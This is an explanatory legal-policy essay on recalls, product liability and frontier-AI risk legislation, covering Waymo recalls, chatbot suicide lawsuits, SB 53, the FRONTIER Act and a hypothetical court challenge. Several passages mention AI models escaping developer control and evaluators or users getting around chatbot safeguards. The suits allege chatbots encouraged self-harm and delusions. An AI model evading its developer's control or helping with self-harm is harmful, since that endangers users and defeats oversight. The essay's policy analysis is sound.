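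Waymo traced the problem to an August software release that changed how its cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The cars were designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Waymo had already installed new software on all of the vehicles by November 17.

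Nobody had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, because Waymo itself recalled the software. The citations alone would have been hard to interpret. Waymo received about one per 1.2 million miles over about seven weeks, but most of those miles were nowhere near a school bus. A better measure is the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the cars failed to wait, and NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters.

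The new software did not end the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus was loading students. The preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate. An investigator could blame the assistant, the software that relied on the answer, or the way Waymo had designed the exchange.

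In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since the software update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate.

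Recalls can also restrict how a company uses a product while it works on a repair. Earlier in 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let its cars drive into flooded roads, and limited where and when they ran in bad weather, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones, according to a separate NHTSA recall letter. In November Waymo announced two more recalls, because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and could fail to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. By then California had barred the cars from its freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

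### Proving that a design was defective

A recall prevents future injuries, but people who are already hurt must sue for compensation. In *Wheels*, Leventhal noted that the vehicle safety act supplements product liability law without adopting its rules. Most American courts use some form of the risk-utility test to decide whether a product's design was defective. Under the best-known version, in the 1998 edition of the Restatement of Torts, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe."

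Suppose a power saw sold without a guard causes injuries that cost an average of $60 per saw over its life, and a guard would prevent two-thirds of them. The guard would then prevent $40 in injury costs per saw. If it adds $25 to the price and does not interfere with the saw's use, the saw without it is probably defective. But the manufacturer has a good defense if the guard also makes the saw useless for half the jobs people buy it for. This comparison resembles the Hand formula, but it concerns the product's design rather than the care its maker took.

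The plaintiff usually has to propose a safer alternative design and show that it would have prevented or reduced the injury. This gives the jury two designs to compare, so it does not need to decide in the abstract how much risk is acceptable. EPA lacked such a comparison when it defended its asbestos ban. But the requirement favors manufacturers when there is little evidence, and an injured person may need to hire expensive experts to design a safer product.

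Some states put less of this burden on the plaintiff. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A California plaintiff can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

### Chatbots as products

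To use these rules against an AI company, a plaintiff must first persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. Product liability law developed for physical goods, and courts have generally refused to apply it to the ideas in books and films. The leading early ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots and that the company had released the app without adequate protection for children.

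In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered either question.

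Design and ideas may be hard to separate. A missing age check is clearly a design choice. But if a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, the harmful feature is the text, and the company's design choices made that text more or less likely.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's design choices made this foreseeable. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

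OpenAI's defense resembles GM's argument that owners had overloaded their trucks. The vehicle safety act makes a manufacturer responsible for misuse it should expect, and product liability law is generally similar. If teenagers commonly get around a safeguard by claiming to be writing a story, for example, a court could treat that as ordinary use. The plaintiffs could propose an alternative design that ends such conversations or alerts a parent, but they would have to address its drawbacks, such as cutting off people who find it helpful to talk.

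Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. As Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. These allegations have not been proven. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. The states may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety than to prove a design defect, because they could compare the company's public statements with what it knew and would not have to propose a better chatbot.

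### Strengths and limits of acting afterward

Recalls and lawsuits let the government and injured people respond to dangers that no legislator foresaw. Congress wrote the vehicle safety act decades before anyone sold rides in driverless cars, yet NHTSA could apply it to those cars without new legislation. Recalls can also be fast. Waymo changed its software within two months of the first known incident, whereas the Commission's second magnet rule took years. Both recalls and suits can force a company to hand over evidence that outsiders could not otherwise get, and the threat of either gives it a reason to fix problems early.

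Recalls and damages suits work best when failures are frequent enough to reveal a pattern but not yet catastrophic. NHTSA's 2016 position would allow a recall before the first failure, but only if someone already knows the cause. A damages suit normally requires an injury, and the Restatement's test covers only foreseeable risks. Recalls and suits may therefore both miss a harm with no precedent until it happens. NHTSA also has to choose to investigate, and GAO noted that courts presume they cannot review a decision not to.

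Lawsuits give a company too little reason to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would save money by skipping a $300 million-a-year precaution that removed the risk. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

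Congress dealt with a similar problem for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now combines compulsory insurance, an industry-wide fund and a cap on liability. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) suggests another approach, in which courts would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster. The damages would reflect the larger risk, so the company would pay for some of that risk while it still had the money. But a jury would have to estimate from little data how likely the disaster had been.

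Causes can also be hard to trace. The X-car drivers could not separate the effect of the brakes from that of the road, even with hundreds of cars available for testing. Driverless cars are easier to investigate in one respect, because they record video and the software's decisions, but responsibility can still be unclear, as it was in the January incident in Austin.

Tracing an attack to a chatbot that helped someone plan it would be harder still. If the chatbot raised an attacker's chance of success from 10 to 15 percent, it would be responsible for about a third of the successful attacks. But no single victim could show that it more likely than not made the difference, so every victim could lose under the ordinary burden of proof.

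## How are frontier AI risk thresholds written today?

Recalls and damages suits mostly follow an injury, so legislators worried about AI catastrophes have tried to write rules that apply before any harm occurs. The state laws enacted so far make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. None of them prohibits companies from releasing a model that is too dangerous, though California and New York both came close to enacting such a ban. Several bills in Congress would let the federal government block a model, but none has passed.

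These texts mostly describe the likelihood of harm in words rather than numbers, which leaves it vague. This is less of a problem when the wording determines what a company must disclose, because a company in doubt can disclose more. But when it determines whether a release is forbidden or an official may stop one, the company needs to know whether its model crosses the threshold.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

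Most recent American texts borrow their definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

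- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

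The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses nearly the same definition. It adds cyber weapons to the list and covers any help with weapons "that is not publicly available," even if that help is not expert-level. It also excludes falls in the value of a company's shares, which could otherwise be large enough to count as a catastrophe.

The single-incident requirement leaves out a lot of harm. If a model helped 100 unconnected attackers kill ten people each, 1,000 people would die without any one incident meeting the threshold. Asbestos deaths would not count either, since no single incident causes them.

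Neither "foreseeable" nor "material" corresponds to a probability. A 1 in 10 chance that a model will contribute to 60 deaths is surely material and a 1 in 10 billion chance surely isn't, but the definition gives developers little guidance on the probabilities in between.

Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to cover, because anyone with the training records can check it. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise that threshold but not lower it. If a model below the threshold turned out to be just as dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

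### The bans that failed

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for much besides training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass."

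SB 1047 used the phrase "unreasonable risk", as Congress had for toys and chemicals, but without an agency to interpret it. The developer would have judged the risk first. If the state attorney general disagreed and sued, a judge would have decided. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

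Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected more to the bill's scope, which depended on a model's size and cost, than to the word "unreasonable." He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would cover large models even in harmless uses.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

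Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it using SB 53 as a model. They made the changes in 2026. The table compares the two versions.

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
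| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| What follows | The developer may not deploy the model | The developer must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act covers smaller disasters than the original, but it no longer makes a dangerous release illegal. Its main duties take effect on January 1, 2027.

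### Disclosure instead of a ban

SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Each company chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, and its framework must explain them. The company must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and regularly summarize the risks from models it uses internally.

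The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In a typical case, the state would have to prove that a company failed to publish something, made a misleading statement or broke its own framework, but not that the risk was too high. That makes SB 53 much easier to enforce than SB 1047 would have been, but a company could comply with it and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

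*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a note from the law firm DLA Piper, counted three state laws on frontier developers in June. The third is apparently Illinois's SB 315, which is the same kind of law as the other two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports signs of a consensus forming around safety frameworks that companies publish and carry out. The failure of the two bans probably contributed to this consensus, since legislators could agree more easily on requiring companies to explain their safety practices than on how much danger to allow.

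### Acceptable risk in Europe

European rules come closer to forbidding a release. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

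A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to decide in advance what would make each systemic risk acceptable. It must divide each risk into tiers defined at least partly by what a model can do, and it may add an estimate of the risk itself. It must allow a safety margin, because tests can miss a capability and safeguards can fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

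The code has no equivalent of California's 50 casualties, so the company chooses both the severity and the likelihood. The company must justify both to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the act's rules on general-purpose models. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel it or change the amount.

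### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. It included a voluntary federal testing program and a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

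Much of the July bill resembles SB 53, but it adds a standard for how far companies must reduce catastrophic risk. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Of the measures described so far, only this one expressly calls for weighing the probability of a disaster against something else, though it sets no limit on that probability.

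Suppose people expect a model to bring $20 billion in benefits. If it has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3 percent the expected harm is $30 billion and it fails. If the only possible disaster would cost $2 billion, twice the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, the model passes even if the disaster is certain.

The test also differs from the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the developer of the first model could spend $100 million to reduce the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. That would lower the expected harm by $5 billion, so leaving out the precaution would be negligent under the Hand formula. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the developer's mitigation was already acceptable. A model that is useful enough could therefore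 pass even if its developer left out cheap safeguards.

The bill does not define "anticipated benefits" or specify whose benefits count. A developer might include its own revenue, the time its customers save, and cures that researchers might find with the model's help. Estimates of these benefits could be as speculative as the estimates of disaster, and the developer would know much more about them than anyone else.

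Licensed private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would apply the test. A "very large" developer would have to hire one and give it access to records, staff and systems. A developer counts as very large if it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. The auditor would report to the company and the government at least every six months, list any weaknesses and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would respond.

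But the bill does not directly prohibit a company from releasing a model that fails the test. The penalties, up to $1 million a day, are for offenses such as not hiring an auditor, refusing access, or misrepresenting something in a report. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, and they could make the test more like a release standard. Without such regulations, a company could truthfully describe an inadequate plan and proceed, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

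The test puts more direct pressure on the auditors. The Under Secretary can license an auditor only after finding that every element of its plan, including its measurements and methods, is adequate to ensure that models reach the acceptable level. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models the auditor verified fall short of that level, unless the auditor had pointed out the problem and the developer ignored it. An auditor could therefore lose its license for being too lenient, although being too strict could lose it a very large client. Any numerical limit on probability would likely appear first in the auditors' plans, and two auditors might choose different limits.

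For smaller companies, the bill relies on their own frameworks. A "large" developer must publish the risk thresholds it uses and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. A developer counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A startup that had spent $3 billion but had almost no revenue would be exempt from these duties, though it would still have to publish reports on new models and disclose serious incidents.

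### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's real power to stop a model is in its section on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The procedure would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary can skip it but must explain why in writing.
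2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
3. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, holds the hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order first, with written findings and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings.
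5. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal trial court in Washington. The court may set the order aside if it is arbitrary and capricious or otherwise unlawful.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, new models trained largely on its outputs.

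This power resembles EPA's emergency suspension of a pesticide more than its power over chemicals, which requires a judge's approval. A company could spend 45 days under a provisional order, during which courts could consider only constitutional claims. If the Secretary then let the order lapse, no court would ever review the evidence behind it. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days might be long enough to ruin a product launch.

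The bill defines "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers any model that poses such a risk today, even if the harm is years away. The D.C. Circuit read "imminent" almost as broadly for pesticides, but it required a substantial likelihood of serious harm, and the bill does not.

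The Secretary also wouldn't have to weigh the model's benefits. A model whose benefits outweighed a foreseeable and material risk could therefore pass the auditor's test and still be subject to an emergency order. The Secretary wouldn't have to choose the least burdensome measure at the start, but would have to lift any part of the order once it was no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

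### Anthropic's draft and the latest bills

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

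This is narrower than the FRONTIER Act, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and crimes that a model commits on its own. Requiring the risk to be imminent could also exclude a model that might help someone build a weapon over the next two years, depending on how Congress defined "imminent". Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Hashim has a point if the draft would replace broader powers, but supporters of the draft could reply that a narrow power written into law is more dependable than pressure from the White House.

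Other members of Congress have proposed different tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had discussed a "duty of care" for AI companies, together with a power to block unsafe models. Duty of care is a term from negligence law, so it would probably bring back something like the Hand formula. A bill announced in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026).

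Three more bills were under consideration by early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

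The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this emergency power as one for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger." The power would take effect almost at once, but most other requirements would take 18 months to do so.

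The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would not depend on casualty figures or estimates of the probability of a disaster, though officials would still need some reason for choosing a particular rate.

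Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a license for advanced models and approval before each release. AI developers would then be in much the same position as pesticide makers, so a model would presumably stay off the market if the evidence about it was inconclusive.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three December bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision drops a central provision of the July bill that would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers about risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

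The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the bills that have not become law by then.

### The administration's reviews

Meanwhile, the Trump administration has been reviewing models without a new statute. An executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a task force under Jay Clayton that was shaping the government's relationship with developers. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

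These reviews may have become less voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already wait for approval. It is unclear how much risk would lead officials to object, or what law they would use against a company that refused to cooperate.

A truly voluntary review needs no statutory authority, because the company agrees to it. For the same reason, it may not produce a formal finding of risk, a public record or a decision that anyone can challenge in court. A company that would rather delay a model than anger the White House has little reason to demand any of these.

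The July FRONTIER Act would restrict this kind of informal control. It would create emergency orders and make them the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore any other restriction based on that danger, or sue to block it.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it

The table covers the state measures, the EU code and the July FRONTIER Act. None gives a number for likelihood, so the likelihood column shows the words they use.

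| Text | Number for severity | Words for likelihood | Who decides | Who bears the burden | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $500 million for some harms; "mass casualties" undefined | "Unreasonable risk" | The developer, then a court | State attorney general | Civil trial |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer, using its own thresholds | State attorney general, to prove a violation | Civil suit for penalties |
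| RAISE Act, 2025 version | 100 people or $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk" | The developer, then a court | State attorney general | Civil trial |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer, using its own thresholds | State attorney general, to prove a violation | Civil suit for penalties |
| EU code of practice | None | "Acceptable" | The developer, supervised by the European Commission | The developer must justify its decision; the Commission must establish a breach | EU courts can cancel or change a fine |
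| FRONTIER Act, audits | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Benefits must outweigh risk | A licensed auditor | Not assigned | Civil suit over duties such as hiring an auditor and reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Present or impending" | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, at the hearing | Arbitrary-and-capricious review of a final order |

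Of the measures in the table, only the emergency order would lead to both a federal decision to stop a model and a court case about whether the evidence supported that decision. Disputes over the bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have gone to trial, with no agency decision for the judge to defer to.

### How companies set their own thresholds

SB 53 and the EU code both rely heavily on thresholds that companies write themselves. Most are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to cause harm.

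OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, is a typical example. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help beyond what people could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests the model, an internal safety group reviews the results, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release. At the higher "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development.

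The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm," which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both thresholds are far above those in SB 53, which are 50 people and $1 billion. A company that designed its safeguards only around its own definition could overlook disasters that the law counts as catastrophic, although SB 53 requires the company's published framework to address those too.

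Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test what a model does before releasing it, whereas nobody can observe the probability of an attack that has never happened. But the same capability can create very different risks. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of building a working weapon from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If ten novices try each year, the expected number of successes per year rises from 0.01 to 0.1. If only one tries, it rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The model crosses the same threshold in both cases, but the risk is ten times greater when ten novices try. Safeguards that stop most requests for help would also reduce the risk without changing the model's capability.

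SB 53 gives these private thresholds some legal force. Once a large developer publishes a framework, it has to follow it, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. The July FRONTIER Act would impose the same duty nationally. Under both, however, a company can change its framework. It can, for example, raise a threshold that a new model is about to cross, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

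## Would these AI thresholds hold up in court?

No American court appears to have reviewed a decision to block an AI model over the risk that it might cause a catastrophe. The likely arguments are easiest to follow in a hypothetical case.

Suppose a developer is about to release a new frontier model. Government evaluators ask people with no training in biology to plan how to make a dangerous virus. Using only the internet, 10 percent of them produce a plan that specialists consider workable. With help from the model, and with its safeguards switched off, 40 percent do. When the safeguards are switched back on, the evaluators get around them in 3 of 50 attempts. Ten experts estimate the chance that releasing the model will lead to an epidemic that kills ten million people. Nine say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 10,000. Nobody has ever caused an epidemic with the help of AI, but the government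 wants to stop the release.

### An emergency order

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's release after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." A judge applying arbitrary-and-capricious review would decide only whether the Secretary had dealt with the evidence rationally, not how dangerous the model was.

The developer would probably challenge the tests first, arguing that a written plan is far from a working virus and that the most alarming result came from a version of the model the public would never use. The government could respond that 3 of 50 attempts got past the safeguards. If each attempt has that 6 percent chance of success, a persistent user would need about 17 tries on average.

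The developer might also argue that rival models already give the same help. The U.S. House bill covers only help with weapons "that is not publicly available," which seems to exempt a model that adds nothing new. But the bill's exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model," its term for a general-purpose AI model. A court would probably read the two provisions together and disregard what rival models offer, because otherwise the first dangerous release would excuse every later one.

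The word "imminent" gives the developer a better argument, because no evidence suggests that an attack is close. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would interpret the word without deferring to the Secretary. The government would respond that the bill's definition allows for a "present" risk, and that the risk is present from the day the model goes on sale. Appeals would go to the D.C. Circuit, which read "imminent" broadly in pesticide law but required a substantial likelihood of serious harm. If the court applied that test here, the government would have trouble meeting it with nine experts who put the risk at 1 in a million.

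The developer could also argue that a milder measure would have been enough. An order may cover only some users, uses or means of access, so the Secretary could have let vetted laboratories use the model. Even when a statute does not require the least burdensome measure, agencies must consider obvious alternatives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily when it scrapped a requirement for automatic seatbelts or airbags without considering a rule for airbags alone. The Secretary might meet this duty with a reasoned page on why restricted access would not work, whereas the Fifth Circuit wanted EPA to calculate the effect of each milder way of regulating asbestos.

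*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) would help the government defend the prediction itself. The Supreme Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that buried waste would not leak, although nobody had experience storing it permanently. The Court said judges should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science." But the nuclear regulator had decades of experience, and a new office in the Commerce Department would have very little.

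The bill would also help the Secretary build a sound record. A final order needs a written statement of its factual basis, and at the hearing the developer must receive all the information the Secretary relied on. This should prevent the kind of late evidence that hurt EPA in the asbestos case. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include an assessment that applies them. This rule is sensible, but it gives a cautious Secretary a reason not to publish any methods.

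The government would probably win the hypothetical case under this design, as long as it explained why it gave weight to the one pessimistic expert and why it rejected restricted access. The developer might do better by challenging the procedure. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the government to close dangerous mines without a prior hearing, partly because owners could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. An AI developer might wait as long as 40 days for a decision, with almost no access to a court in the meantime.

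The exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to the emergency power itself. A developer who objected only to how the Secretary used it in one case might have to wait for a final order, which could expire before the judge ruled.

Without such a statute, the executive branch may still act, with fewer safeguards for the company. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls on June 12, 2026, to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock, a legal researcher, considers the legal authority for the order potentially questionable and notes that the company received no due process. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would at least have received the evidence and a hearing, and it could have sued after a final order.

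### A petition to a judge

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge would make the decision instead of the Secretary. The Commerce Department would have to petition the court, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, as Hashim reported. The judge would hear both sides' experts and decide who was right, much as in the trial over General Motors' X-cars.

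The government would presumably have to persuade the judge that a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of an epidemic probably existed, not that an epidemic was more likely than not. But the draft doesn't specify how large that risk must be, so the judge would have to choose a figure, at least implicitly. The developer would call the nine optimistic experts to testify, and the judge could find them more convincing than the tenth. Evidence that was good enough for an emergency order could therefore fail here.

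The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The omission may matter less than it seems, since the government's whole case would be about that harm. But in a close case, only the developer could point to a sentence in the statute requiring the judge to consider the harm it raises.

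The evaluators could also be a problem, because under the draft they certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The developer in the invented case might present a favorable report from an evaluator it had paid, and the judge would have to decide how much weight to give it.

The draft's defenders reasonably answer that a president could use an emergency power to punish a company he disliked. Hashim, who opposes the draft, thinks it shows the influence of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has already targeted. A government victory under this design would also be fairly secure, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. The main drawback is delay, since the X-car litigation took about five years and a model's commercial life may be over in one. A judge might be able to stop the release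 temporarily during the case, but the government would first have to show that it was likely to win.

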